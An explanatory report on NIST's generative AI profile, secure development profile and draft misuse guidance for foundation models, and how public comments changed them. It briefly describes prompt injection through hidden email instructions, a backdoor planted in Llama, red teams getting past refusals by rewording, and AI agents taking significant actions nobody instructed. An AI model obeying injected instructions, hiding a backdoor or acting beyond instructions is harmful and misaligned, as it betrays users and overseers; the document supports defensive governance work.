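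NIST's "information security" risk covers two problems. Generative AI can help people attack other systems, for instance by finding flaws, writing code to exploit them or drafting phishing emails. AI systems are also vulnerable to attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning and theft of their weights.

MS-2.7-007 covers both problems in one red-teaming exercise. A company with an email assistant would ask it to write a convincing phishing message, then send it an email containing hidden instructions. The company would also try older attacks on machine learning, such as membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and "sponge examples", which are inputs that make a model use far more computing power than normal. NIST does not specify a number of attempts or a pass mark. Under GV-1.3-002, the company sets its own minimum thresholds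 and uses them to decide whether to release the system.

The profile's list of attacks predates the wide use of AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages or running code. The profile links to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a new draft that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. A team about to test an agent would do better to take its attacks from the new draft, even though the text may still change.

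MS-2.7-008 is to verify that fine-tuning has not compromised a model's safety and security controls. A developer could run the same set of harmful requests and injection attempts on the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the results. This would reveal a general loss of caution, but it would probably miss a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues put into Llama, because the test set is unlikely to contain the trigger.

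### The value chain

The value chain is everything a developer gets from others, including datasets, trained models and software libraries. NIST considers the risk from these suppliers greater for generative AI than for ordinary software. Training data may be too large for people to vet, and because foundation models are difficult to train, many products depend on the same few. When one of those products fails, it can be hard to tell which component caused the problem. The benchmarks developers use to choose a model may also be unreliable, because common benchmark datasets contain wrong labels.

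Suggested action GV-6.1-007 is to list every outside party with access to the organisation's content and to keep a list of approved AI suppliers. A small company could use a spreadsheet with a row each for the model provider, the cloud host and the contractor who labels data. This costs very little, and after a leak the company can use it to decide whom to call first.

MG-3.1-005 is to review documents such as model cards, in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model and what the model does badly. A card is the supplier's own account and may not cover the buyer's use. Under MG-3.1-003, the buyer therefore reassesses the risks after fine-tuning a model, after connecting it to documents from which it draws its answers, or before using it for a purpose the first tests did not cover. For example, if the supplier tested a model mainly on general questions in English, a start-up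 that wants it to summarise Polish tenancy agreements will have to do its own tests.

MG-3.2-002 is one of the most useful actions on suppliers, although it does not have the value chain tag. Under it, a developer documents how it has adapted a model, and NIST adds that access to the original version helps with debugging. A developer who gives both versions the same prompt can often see whether a fault came from the original model or from the fine-tuning.

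The advice on contracts is harder for smaller organisations to follow. GV-6.2-007 includes asking suppliers to report serious incidents, commit to response times and accept a clear division of liability. A large bank may get such terms, but a company that buys access to a model online usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, so all it can do is read them before choosing a supplier.

### Compared with the secure development profile

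Model weights, which both profiles cover, show the difference in method clearly. Booth and colleagues recommend particular protections for them, such as separate storage. The nearest action in AI 600-1, MS-2.7-001, is to use established security measures to assess how likely and how serious various threats are, including backdoors, data breaches, eavesdropping and the theft of weights. A developer who did this would know how exposed the weights were but would have to look elsewhere for ways to protect them.

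MG-3.1-002 is broader still. It covers testing for value chain risks such as data poisoning, malware, labour practices and "geopolitical alignment". These risks require very different tests, and few people could carry out all of them.

Some actions are much more concrete. GV-4.3-002 lists the minimum contents of an incident report, such as the date, the system, a description, and who suffered what harm. A two-person company could quickly turn that list into a form. MS-2.11-001 names particular tests for bias. But most actions call for something like a policy or a plan without specifying what it should contain. The secure development profile often lacks practical detail too, so the two profiles differ only in how much they provide.

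AI 600-1 also covers harms outside the scope of a security guide. A legal research tool can invent a court case without having been attacked or tampered with, and a lawyer who relies on the answer could be in serious trouble. Action MS-2.5-003 is to check the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release. Action MP-4.1-002 is to have a process for responding to claims of intellectual property infringement. SP 800-218A has no equivalent of either action.

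### Choosing among 212 actions

NIST does not rank the actions. It says that not all of them apply to everyone, that some may be relevant to developers but not deployers, and that each organisation should decide which to use based on its own circumstances and uses. It also suggests that organisations may want to allocate resources according to the severity and likelihood of harm. Booth and colleagues, by contrast, give every task a priority.

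The best argument for such a broad profile is that a company often doesn't know in advance which kind of failure will hurt it. A start-up that thinks of AI risk as hacking may never have considered that its product works badly in some dialects, or that users will tell it about a mental health crisis. A broad profile also gives engineers, lawyers and buyers shared terms, within and across countries. In a keynote, Schlenoff, a NIST official, quoted IBM as calling the parent framework a way to align American AI policy with that of allies. IBM sells in many countries, so it has more to gain from this alignment than a start-up with one product.

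A small team may not have the time or expertise to carry out 212 actions. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) warned soon after publication that the actions were wide-ranging and might require experience in governance, system design and testing, among other fields. Several are also written for organisations with a large staff. Under MS-1.3-003, the people who run red-teaming and similar exercises should not be directly involved in developing the same model, which is impossible if a company's only three employees all built it. MP-1.1-002 involves "socio-cultural and other domain experts", and MS-2.12-004 involves verifying that carbon offset programmes work.

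NIST never meant any organisation to take every action in the profile. In a note to readers of the April 2024 draft, it mentioned a plan to put the actions online so that organisations could search them by keyword and risk. Organisations can use the tags in the final version to make the same kind of selection on paper. A company concerned only with information security and the value chain would have 78 actions to consider, nine of which have both tags.

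This answers only part of the objection. Seventy-eight is still a lot, and the tags are not reliable enough to choose by. GV-6.2-005 covers backing up data, including model weights, which a company needs if an attacker or a careless employee destroys the originals. NIST tagged it only with harmful bias and homogenization. GV-6.2-006, on fallback arrangements such as manual processing, has only the information integrity tag. A team that filtered for security would miss both. The short list of nine also omits both the check on fine-tuning and the red-teaming exercise described above.

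A small team is better off starting with the twelve risks, which NIST defines in less than two pages. It can pick the few that would harm its customers most, then look through the tables for actions it can manage, ignoring the tags where they make no sense. For the security work, SP 800-218A gives more direct instructions and a rough order for following them.

### The revision ordered in 2025

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove all mention of climate change, misinformation and diversity programmes from the Risk Management Framework. The instruction does not name the generative AI profile. If NIST applied it to the profile, the section on information integrity would probably change most, since misinformation is central to it, but many of the section's actions are about tracing content and could stay with little rewording. The passages on bias,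 diverse teams and carbon emissions could also be cut. The material on information security and suppliers contains hardly anything to remove.

NIST had not announced a finished revision of its AI Risk Management Framework by late 2026. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the Action Plan, and it says on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page that version 1.0 is under revision. Meanwhile, it has continued to build on the existing framework, with a concept note in April for another profile, on critical infrastructure. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page, updated on 30 September, gives a contact address for the framework team but no news of a new version. For now, organisations still have the 2023 framework and the 2024 profile to work from.

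A change to the profile could have legal effects in Texas. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to incite people to harm themselves. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognised risk framework. The profile's 212 actions are optional and unranked, so it is unclear what substantial compliance would require. A company relying on this defence should at least keep a written record of which actions it chose and why, and review it whenever NIST publishes a new version.

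## The US draft on misuse of foundation models (NIST AI 800-1)

AI 800-1 is NIST's guide for developers who want to stop people from deliberately using a working model to cause harm. The current text is the second public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which the U.S. AI Safety Institute published on 15 January 2025. The institute was a unit of NIST, which has since renamed it twice. The draft covers misuse such as making chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and creating sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented.

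The guide is voluntary and meant mainly for the companies that first develop a model. It uses Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so it formally covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. It leaves out accidents and smaller specialised models, although the institute notes that people can misuse many of these models too.

### Objectives, practices and records

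The draft sets seven objectives for developers. Under each objective, it lists practices for achieving it, recommendations on details that often determine whether a practice works, and documentation to show what the developer did.

| Objective | Practices | Recommendations | Main records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse | 3 | 19 | Existing models used for comparison; a list of threats; a risk assessment for each |
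| 2. Plan to manage it | 2 | 10 | How safeguards match capabilities; what to do if they prove inadequate |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | 2 | 9 | Evidence on the risk of theft; security measures in place |
| 4. Measure the risk | 2 | 17 | Tests and results, in enough detail to repeat them; who tried to beat the safeguards, and how far they got |
| 5. Mitigate it before deployment | 3 | 9 | Safeguards and evidence that they work; the reasons for the release decision |
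| 6. Monitor and respond | 5 | 18 | Monitoring methods; roles in an incident; policies for people who report flaws |
| 7. Disclose | 3 | 12 | A public transparency report; who receives further details; how incidents are reported |

The draft contains 20 practices and 94 recommendations, none of which has a priority rating like those in SP 800-218A. A developer may replace any practice with another, but should record why the replacement works at least as well.

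### Forecasting misuse before training

Objective 1 starts before the developer trains the model, when there is nothing to test. Practice 1.1 therefore recommends studying proxy models, models already in use that are likely to have similar capabilities. The developer finds out how often people misuse them, how much they help with harmful tasks and how well their safeguards have worked. Widely used and well-studied proxies are best, but weaker models are also informative, because if a weaker model already poses a risk, the new one may well pose it too. The developer should give such risks priority in testing.

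Suppose a company is planning a general-purpose model for office work, and criminals have used its closest proxy to write fraudulent emails. Practice 1.2 is to turn that information into a threat profile. This one might read as follows:

- **Actor:** a criminal group that wants money.
- **Chain of tasks:** choose target companies, gather public information about their staff, write a convincing request for payment, persuade somebody to pay, and move the money.
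- **What the model adds:** a lot of help with the research and writing, but little with moving the money.
- **Harm:** financial losses to the victims.

A foreign intelligence service could use the same skills for espionage, but it has different resources and aims, so it needs its own profile.

Under practice 1.3, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. To do this, the developer considers how many such groups exist, what they could already do without the model, and what obstacles they face. For example, a bank that calls customers to confirm unusual payments reduces the risk however well the model writes.

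### Marginal risk

AI 800-1 applies to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could do without it. A fraudster can already write scam emails by hand or with another chatbot, so a developer should not count that existing harm against the new model.

The draft's appendix on cyber misuse shows how to estimate a model's marginal risk. The likelihood of each attack is hard to predict, so the developer can start with the harm that a whole category of attacks already causes. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of attackers' time. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so attackers can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If harm grows in proportion, the marginal risk is 25% of the baseline. For a type of fraud that costs victims $40 million a year, that would be another $10 million a year.

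A model might also make each attempt more likely to succeed, or let people without the necessary skills take part. The institute warns that these effects are unlikely to be strictly proportional. Each additional target may be harder to defraud, which would keep the increase below 25%, but cheaper attacks may attract more criminals and push it higher. For rare disasters, the appendix suggests the more traditional method of multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood.

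The result depends heavily on the baseline. If an existing chatbot already saves the fraudsters half of that research time, their attacks take 90% as long as they used to. The new model cuts this to 80%, so the number of attempts rises by only 12.5%. This fairly measures what the new model adds, but it can hide a large increase over several releases. If ten models each raised the risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase would be 63%, and every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Developers could detect the cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, but none of the 20 practices includes this comparison.

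### Planning safeguards and protecting the weights

Objective 2 is to match safeguards to the capabilities the developer expects (practice 2.1) and to plan the time, staff and research those safeguards will require (practice 2.2). For the fraud profile, the company might train its model to refuse requests for deceptive payment demands, require customers to open accounts, and watch for accounts that produce hundreds of similar messages. It should also write down early what it will do if tests show that these measures are inadequate, because this is harder to decide honestly when the launch is close.

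Account checks and monitoring can't stop fraudsters who have their own copy of the weights. Objective 3 therefore deals with theft, though only "if necessary", since stealing some models would add little risk. Under practice 3.1, the developer considers who might want to steal the model, including its own employees, and how well its security compares with guidance such as NIST's SSDF. It may also hire people to try to break in. Under practice 3.2, the developer puts suitable protection in place, such as blocking very large data transfers or requiring two people to approve access to the weights. SP 800-218A has more detail on this work.

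An unusually strict recommendation under practice 3.2 is that developers should build a model that relies on secrecy for its safety only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. If they learn that the risk has grown, they should adjust or halt development until it is under control.

### Testing what the model can do

Objective 4 has two practices. Practice 4.1 is to test whether the model can perform a harmful task, and practice 4.2 is to test whether people can get it to do so despite the safeguards.

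For capability tests, the institute suggests starting with cheap, automated ones and moving to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Cheap tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. In "capture the flag" exercises, for instance, a model tries to break into a deliberately flawed computer system and find a hidden piece of text. If it fails exercises that human experts finish quickly, it is unlikely to manage real break-ins that take those experts much longer. But a model that succeeds may still fail against real systems, because many of the exercises are small puzzles designed to be solvable.

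Tests can also resemble the harmful task without causing harm. For the fraud profile, the company could invent a firm with fictional employees, ask the model to research them and write a payment request, and have fraud investigators grade the result. An uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the model's help, is more informative but slower.

Testers should get the best performance they can from the model by improving prompts, giving it tools or fine-tuning it, because a serious attacker would do the same. If attackers could spend more time or money than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. The developer should also check whether the test questions were in the training data, since a model trained on the answers may look more capable than it is.

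Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming. The red team needs a clear goal, relevant expertise, independence from the developer and at least as much information as an attacker would have. If it has less time or money than real attackers, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access to the model or splitting the task into easier parts. The developer should also consider waiving any terms of service that would forbid the attempt. The developer should record the team's skills, resources and access as well as its success rate, because a red team's failure means very little if the team had little expertise or time.

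### Deciding whether to release

Under objective 5, the developer collects evidence that its safeguards work (practice 5.1), estimates the risk that remains for each planned form of release (practice 5.2), and decides whether to go ahead, change the plan or wait (practice 5.3).

Suppose the red team in the fraud example gets past the model's refusals within hours, but the company's monitoring catches most attempts to produce emails in bulk. Releasing the weights would be a poor choice, because the monitoring works only on the company's own service. The company could offer the model to a limited group of verified business customers, see how they use it and expand access gradually. It could also delay the release, add safeguards and have the red team test the model again.

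The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after testing ends. The margin should be larger where the possible harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can withdraw a model from its own service but has little control over copies others have downloaded. The institute therefore suggests that developers consider offering a model through an interface for a while before publishing its weights.

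The draft leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer compares the remaining risk with its own tolerance and records its reasons, so two companies with identical test results could make opposite decisions and both follow the guidance. The written record makes a reckless decision easier to challenge, but only if someone outside the company sees it.

### Monitoring and disclosure after release

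Objective 6 is the most labour-intensive for a small company. Practice 6.1 is to monitor for misuse while respecting users' privacy, for instance by running cheap automated scans and then having people review suspicious cases. Practice 6.2 is to decide who responds to an incident and how, with drills if the risk justifies them. The other three help outsiders and employees find and report problems through reporting channels and protection for people who use them (6.3), a promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith and follow the published rules (6.4), and payments for finding flaws (6.5).

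A developer that has published a model's weights cannot watch every user, but it can still read news reports, online forums and security advisories, and ask hosting platforms to pass on evidence of misuse.

Under Objective 7, the developer publishes a transparency report and updates it regularly, for example with each major version (practice 7.1). It also shares more detailed information with other companies where appropriate (7.2) and reports verified misuse to incident databases and other developers (7.3). It may withhold details that would help an attacker or make a safeguard ineffective.

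The company should use what it learns after release to update its original threat profile. If fraudsters turn out to use the model mainly to translate their emails, the company misidentified the bottleneck and needs to revise its estimate. Its published findings also help the next developer who chooses this model as a proxy.

### The difficulties that the institute admits

The U.S. AI Safety Institute sets out seven difficulties, and they limit what any developer can promise after following the guide.

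Three of the challenges the draft identifies make misuse hard to forecast. A foundation model has so many possible uses that its developer will not think of them all. The model is also only one part of a harmful plan, which may require equipment, materials or accomplices that the model cannot supply. Finally, it is hard to predict a model's dangerous capabilities from the amount of data, computing power or parameters that went into it. This last difficulty weakens the case for the draft's own scope, which depends partly on parameter count.

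Another three challenges affect testing. Developers may be unable to imitate a well-funded attacker, and a fully realistic test could be dangerous or unethical. Results may not carry over to the real world. For example, a model may look dangerous on an inexpensive benchmark but fail under more realistic conditions. Finally, some tests need scarce expertise. Information about biological and chemical weapons may be closely guarded, and a developer may not have access to anyone who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make one.

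The seventh difficulty is that safeguards are often brittle. Rewording a request can be enough to get past them, and there are few good methods for testing how a safeguard will hold up in real use. Cyber misuse is especially awkward to guard against, because a model that refuses every request to find flaws in code will frustrate people trying to fix that code.

Developers now combine several kinds of safeguard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five current practices and their limitations: filtering training data, further training to change the model's behaviour, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of the benefit of monitoring and access control, so it has to rely more on the other three.

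Because of these difficulties, the institute acknowledges that developers may find some objectives hard to achieve fully, and that the practices may then only bring them closer. A company that has followed all 20 practices has good evidence that it took care, but it can't guarantee that nobody will misuse its model.

### What other companies should do

The first developer knows most about a model, but other companies control the computers it runs on and the products people use. The institute gives examples of what each could do:

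| Party | Suggested role |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Protect weights on their computers, with security in proportion to the risk of misuse |
| Model hosting platforms | Set terms of service against misuse, and monitor and report violations |
| Companies that adapt, build on or deploy a model | Start from the first developer's information, then manage the risks of their own product |
| App stores and other distribution platforms | Set terms of service, add safeguards to models they offer directly, and report misuse |
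| Outside evaluators and auditors | Check developers' claims and improve testing methods |
| Academic and independent researchers | Develop better safeguards and ways to measure risk |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive threats, enforce the law and help others to assess risk |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws |

This division of work is sensible, but loose enough that some tasks may go undone. A hosting platform may expect the developer to look for dangerous altered versions of its model, while the developer expects the platform to do it. Who is responsible for what was still unsettled in late 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the report of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that need clarifying.

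### A small developer with a capable model

The draft's only direct advice on company size is that implementation "may vary depending on the size and resources of the developer". It does not say which practices a small company could shorten, postpone or leave out.

Other parts of the draft are more helpful because they scale the work to the model's capabilities. According to the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, detailed threat profiles are needed mainly when a model may advance what malicious actors can do. In other cases, a developer can typically use a simpler method, such as comparison with proxy models. A small company whose model is clearly less capable than several well-studied ones could therefore name the closest proxies, explain why its own model is no more dangerous, and run a few of the same public tests to check. It could also reuse threat profiles that larger developers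 have published.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a later draft, AI 800-2, which gives further advice on automated tests and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that organisations use these tests particularly when time or resources are limited, but that NIST does not consider them suitable for every purpose. They work best on stable tasks with answers that a computer can check, and less well when people interact with the model. They are therefore useful for testing whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, but much less useful for testing whether it helps a fraudster deceive an accountant.

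A small company whose model is more capable than the available proxies gets far less relief. Its cheap tests will probably give worrying results, and the next steps require outside experts, an independent red team and strong protection for the weights. The risk to the public depends on the model and on who uses it, and a stolen model is no less dangerous because its developer has only ten employees. It would therefore be wrong to read the sentence on size as permission to skip the serious tests.

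The company can reduce the work by limiting what it releases. It could offer the model only to customers it has vetted, run it with a cloud provider that has better security than its own, and keep the weights private. If it still cannot manage the risk, it could delay development, which the draft lists as a possible measure. Delay would be hard for a start-up with one product, and the draft comes with no money, staff or shared testing service to help. If something has to wait, it would be better to postpone payments for finding flaws and elaborate incident drills than the threat profiles, the tests or the written release decision.

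### A developer who only adapts a model

A company that fine-tunes or builds on another developer's model can start from what that developer has published. The institute tells such companies to review all seven objectives if necessary, paying particular attention to safeguards before release (objective 5) and monitoring afterwards (objective 6). A good transparency report from the first developer, with recommended steps for companies further down the chain, saves a great deal of work. If the report is thin or missing, the company adapting the model has to fill the gaps itself.

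It cannot rely on the original test results either, and should check its own version after fine-tuning, as described in MS-2.7-008 of the generative AI profile. The product's design also affects the risk of misuse. A service that accepts only tenancy agreements and returns a summary is much less useful to a fraudster than an open chat window, even if both use the same model. Limits on the number of messages per account cost very little and may do more against bulk fraud than another round of refusal training.

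A seven-billion-parameter model falls outside the draft's definition, but a company that fine-tunes one can still use the parts of the draft that suit it. A short threat profile, a way for users to report misuse and the ability to block accounts are worthwhile for almost any public chatbot.

### Still a draft in late 2026

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. On 20 October 2026, NIST still called the document "Draft NIST AI 800-1" on its page about control overlays. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, withdrawn the draft or replaced it.

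It is less clear whether anyone is still working on the draft. NIST's list of current drafts, dated 2 March 2026, includes it, but also includes the first draft from 2024 and other documents from as far back as 2019. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, last updated in January 2026, describes the draft as a resource for AI developers and mentions a possible mapping from NIST's security controls to the draft's practices, with resources for that work still pending.

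The draft cites an executive order as part of its basis. That order was revoked five days after the draft came out, but the draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act.

NIST's newer documents partly overlap with AI 800-1. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft NIST announced on 24 November 2026, covers measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Comments are open until 22 February. The document is more likely to be a separate expansion of objective 4 than a renumbered AI 800-1, because it is an initial draft on a narrower subject. Readers could easily confuse the two because its number is SP 2400-801, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks was renumbered from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102.

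NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers AI agents that, during training or testing, take significant actions nobody told them to take. It excludes actions that an operator or attacker instructed, so a criminal's use of a model to commit fraud still falls under AI 800-1.

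## How public comment changed the three US documents

NIST published drafts of all three documents for public comment in 2024 and then revised each one. For SP 800-218A, it also held a workshop on 17 January, more than three months before it released the draft.

| Document | Draft published | Comments due | Days to comment | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | 29 April 2024 | 2 June 2024 | 34 | Final, 26 July 2024 |
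| AI 600-1 | 29 April 2024 | 2 June 2024 | 34 | Final, 26 July 2024 |
| AI 800-1, first draft | 26 July 2024 | 9 September 2024 | 45 | Second draft, 15 January 2025 |
| AI 800-1, second draft | 15 January 2025 | 15 March 2025 | 59 | None known by late 2026 |

NIST finished the first two documents less than eight weeks after comments closed. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) reports that NIST announced the final AI 600-1 and the first draft of AI 800-1 on the same day.

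Comparing a draft with the next version shows what changed but seldom why. NIST may have rewritten a sentence because of one comment, because many people asked for the same change, or because its own staff reconsidered it. A specific new detail that closely follows one commenter's wording is better evidence of influence than a broad theme that many commenters raised.

### SP 800-218A: a longer list for development environments

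OpenPolicy, a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking, submitted its comments on the last day of the period. OpenPolicy (2024) copied rows of the draft table and put its preferred wording beneath them, so its submission also shows parts of the draft.

In the group on preparing the organisation, much of the draft was already close to the final text. It included the note that automated tools should ideally do the vast majority of the security work (PO.3.1), the suggestion that a person review risky results (PO.4.1), and the new task on continuous monitoring (PO.5.3). The clearest change is in PO.5.1, on separating and protecting development environments. OpenPolicy's copy has two items, on limiting users' consumption of computing and on isolating environments from one another. The final row has seven. The additions include advice to look for passwords pasted into scripts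 and to give each part of the training pipeline the least access it needs. Both are specific enough for a small team to act on, unlike much of the table.

OpenPolicy proposed that developers continuously update their security requirements, use "governance tools" when reviewing requirements with suppliers, train staff with real-time threat updates, and build automated compliance checks into their tools. Booth and colleagues kept the general framework's wording for the tasks OpenPolicy wanted to rewrite. OpenPolicy also wanted the profile to cover risks beyond model development, but the final version still excludes deployment and operation.

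The final PO.5.1 includes continuous monitoring of the registry where finished models are stored, which is consistent with OpenPolicy's general argument. But the draft already included continuous monitoring under PO.5.3, so Booth and colleagues could easily have added the item without prompting.

### AI 600-1: half as many actions

The final version of AI 600-1 has 212 suggested actions, down from more than 400 in the April 2024 draft. This is the most obvious cut in any of the three documents, and it made the profile much easier to read through.

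It is harder to tell how much work the cut saved, because NIST may have merged some actions instead of removing them, and a merged action takes as long to carry out as the separate ones it replaced. For example, MG-3.1-002 covers data poisoning, malware, labour practices and geopolitical alignment, and could have been four actions.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), an American trade body with nearly 400 member companies, commented on the spring drafts. SIIA (2024) urged NIST to rely on the AI Risk Management Framework's approach to identifying risks, arguing that the framework had caught on partly because it was flexible enough to cover unforeseen risks. The final profile follows the framework, but this is weak evidence that SIIA's comment influenced it, because NIST had designed the profile as a companion to the framework from the start.

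### AI 800-1: a longer and looser second draft

The changes to the misuse guide are the best documented, because NIST published a summary of them with the second draft. In response to comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, NIST added an appendix on testing models and two on particular kinds of misuse, put more emphasis on marginal risk, made the guidance easier to apply to open models, and added advice for companies other than a model's original developer.

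AI 800-1 therefore grew, while AI 600-1 shrank. The second draft of AI 800-1 has 20 practices, down from 21, but 94 recommendations, up from 83. The last appendix starts on page 19 of the first draft and page 47 of the second. The new appendices are some of the most practical material in the guide.

NIST's summary leaves out several changes in wording that are at least as important. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote both drafts.

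| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk (practice 2.1) | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to expected capabilities |
| Theft (objective 3) | "Manage the risks of model theft" | Protect the model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)" |
| Red teams (practice 4.2) | Rely on independent outside experts | Treat independence as one of several factors |
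| Release (practice 5.3) | Release only if the risk is adequately managed; otherwise consider changing, delaying or cancelling | If the risk cannot be adequately managed, consider changing or delaying the release |
| Sharing information (practice 7.2) | Choose independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | Share with other companies, as appropriate, to advance the science of AI safety |
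| Reporting (practice 7.3) | Report incidents and hazards | Report misuse incidents |

Nearly all of these changes give developers more discretion. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute kept one of its strictest recommendations, to adjust or halt development if a model's safety relies on secrecy and the risk of unauthorised access has grown.

### Marginal risk and open models

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, promotes open AI development and includes companies, universities and non-profits. In its comment, it argued that open models let less wealthy organisations take part in AI and let outsiders look for flaws. It objected to guidance that seemed to expect every developer to withdraw a model or monitor its use, which developers cannot do once the weights are public. It asked the institute to judge models by their marginal risk and to give other companies their share of the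 work.

Mozilla similarly complained that the first draft focused on models built by closed developers in big technology companies. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024), writing in a personal capacity, said the draft treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought".

The second draft explicitly uses the term "marginal risk", as the Alliance wanted. The first draft had already advised developers to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the help available from other tools, but it didn't use the term. SIIA also called for a marginal risk approach, as did *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, by the technology think tank TechFreedom. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, wanted the guide to be consistent with the NTIA's report on open-weight models, which had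 used marginal risk. NIST and the NTIA both belong to the Commerce Department, so the institute had a good reason to follow that report even without the Alliance's comment.

The Alliance pointed out that nobody needs to steal a model that its developer gives away. It wanted the institute to clarify in objective 3 that secrecy matters only for proprietary models at significant risk of theft. The institute added "if necessary" to the objective's title but didn't exempt open models by name. The first draft had a similar qualification in the text below the title, so the change is mostly one of emphasis, but it helps developers of open models see at once that the objective may not apply to them.

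The closest match between a comment and a change is on a smaller point. The Alliance suggested that developers of open models set up "output feedback mechanisms" through which people could report harmful output. In the second draft's list of safeguards, the institute advises developers of models with available weights to "maintain a feedback mechanism to learn of misuse incidents", an item missing from the corresponding list in the first draft. This is fairly good evidence that the institute used the Alliance's comment, or a very similar one. The Alliance also recommended paying people who find flaws, but the first draft already had a practice on that.

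The Alliance had less success when it asked for an account of AI's benefits, citing an estimate of $10 trillion in extra global output. The main text of the second draft mentions benefits only as something to weigh in decisions about risk. The institute also added a suggestion that developers consider offering a model through an interface before publishing its weights. Many open developers would rather publish the weights without doing that first.

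The AI Alliance says on its website that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". The final text does reflect many of them, but this doesn't show that NIST made the changes because of the Alliance.

### Practices that may not work yet

In its comment on AI 800-1, SIIA (2024) argued that the science of measuring misuse was in its infancy and that technical guidance for many of the practices did not exist. It asked the institute to provide guidance for every practice or, where there was none, to label the practice "aspirational" and indicate when guidance might follow.

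SIIA's reason was that lawmakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into statutes, such as Colorado's AI law. A practice that NIST only hoped companies would adopt could then become a legal requirement. SIIA was especially worried about the advice on release decisions, which it thought would be extremely difficult for any developer to follow and perhaps impossible for developers of open models.

The institute did not label any practices. It called the seven objectives "aspirational" outcomes in the first draft and "target" outcomes in the second, dropping from the definition a word SIIA wanted to see more often. It did add a footnote acknowledging that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully, and the new appendices supply some of the missing technical guidance. But the footnote does not solve SIIA's problem, because a legislator who copies a single practice into a bill will not find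 a warning attached to it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, made almost the same request. MIRI (2024) found the first draft too optimistic and wanted it to say explicitly where a proposed practice was not yet feasible or reliable.

But MIRI drew the opposite conclusion to SIIA, which wanted the guidance to expect only what was technically feasible. MIRI argued that uncertainty calls for caution, and that releasing a powerful model widely may be inappropriate if nobody can measure what it can do. If the institute had marked the testing of safeguards as unreliable, SIIA's members could have cited that to argue against making the tests compulsory, and MIRI to argue against releasing the model.

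MIRI also noticed that the first draft warned about only one kind of error, in which a cheap test makes a harmless model look dangerous. MIRI pointed out that a poorly designed test can also make a dangerous model look harmless, for example if the testers don't give the model documents that a real attacker would. The same passage in the second draft still gives only the false alarm as an example, though elsewhere the draft advises testers to allow for attackers who have more resources than the testers do.

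### Thresholds, red lines and safety cases

In the first draft, developers were to decide in advance how much misuse risk was unacceptable. Several commenters wanted this guidance to be stronger or clearer.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), five researchers at the British non-profit GovAI, commented in their own names. They distinguished risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do and which safeguards are in place. Under a capability threshold, for example, a developer might decide not to release a model that can find serious flaws in banking software until its monitoring can catch most attempts to use it that way. The researchers argued that developers should mainly use capability thresholds, because they are easier to test and estimates of risk were still too unreliable to base release decisions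 on. They saw risk thresholds as a way to help set the capability thresholds.

MIRI wanted numerical risk thresholds, and it did not want developers to set them alone. One of its examples was a commitment not to deploy a model if doing so had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people. It conceded that there was no good way to tell whether a model had exceeded such a threshold. For the most severe risks, it therefore also wanted a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and an independent assessment of it. It also proposed "red lines", firm commitments to stop development or limit release if tests revealed certain capabilities.

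The GovAI researchers recommended safety cases too, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They noted that the nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases.

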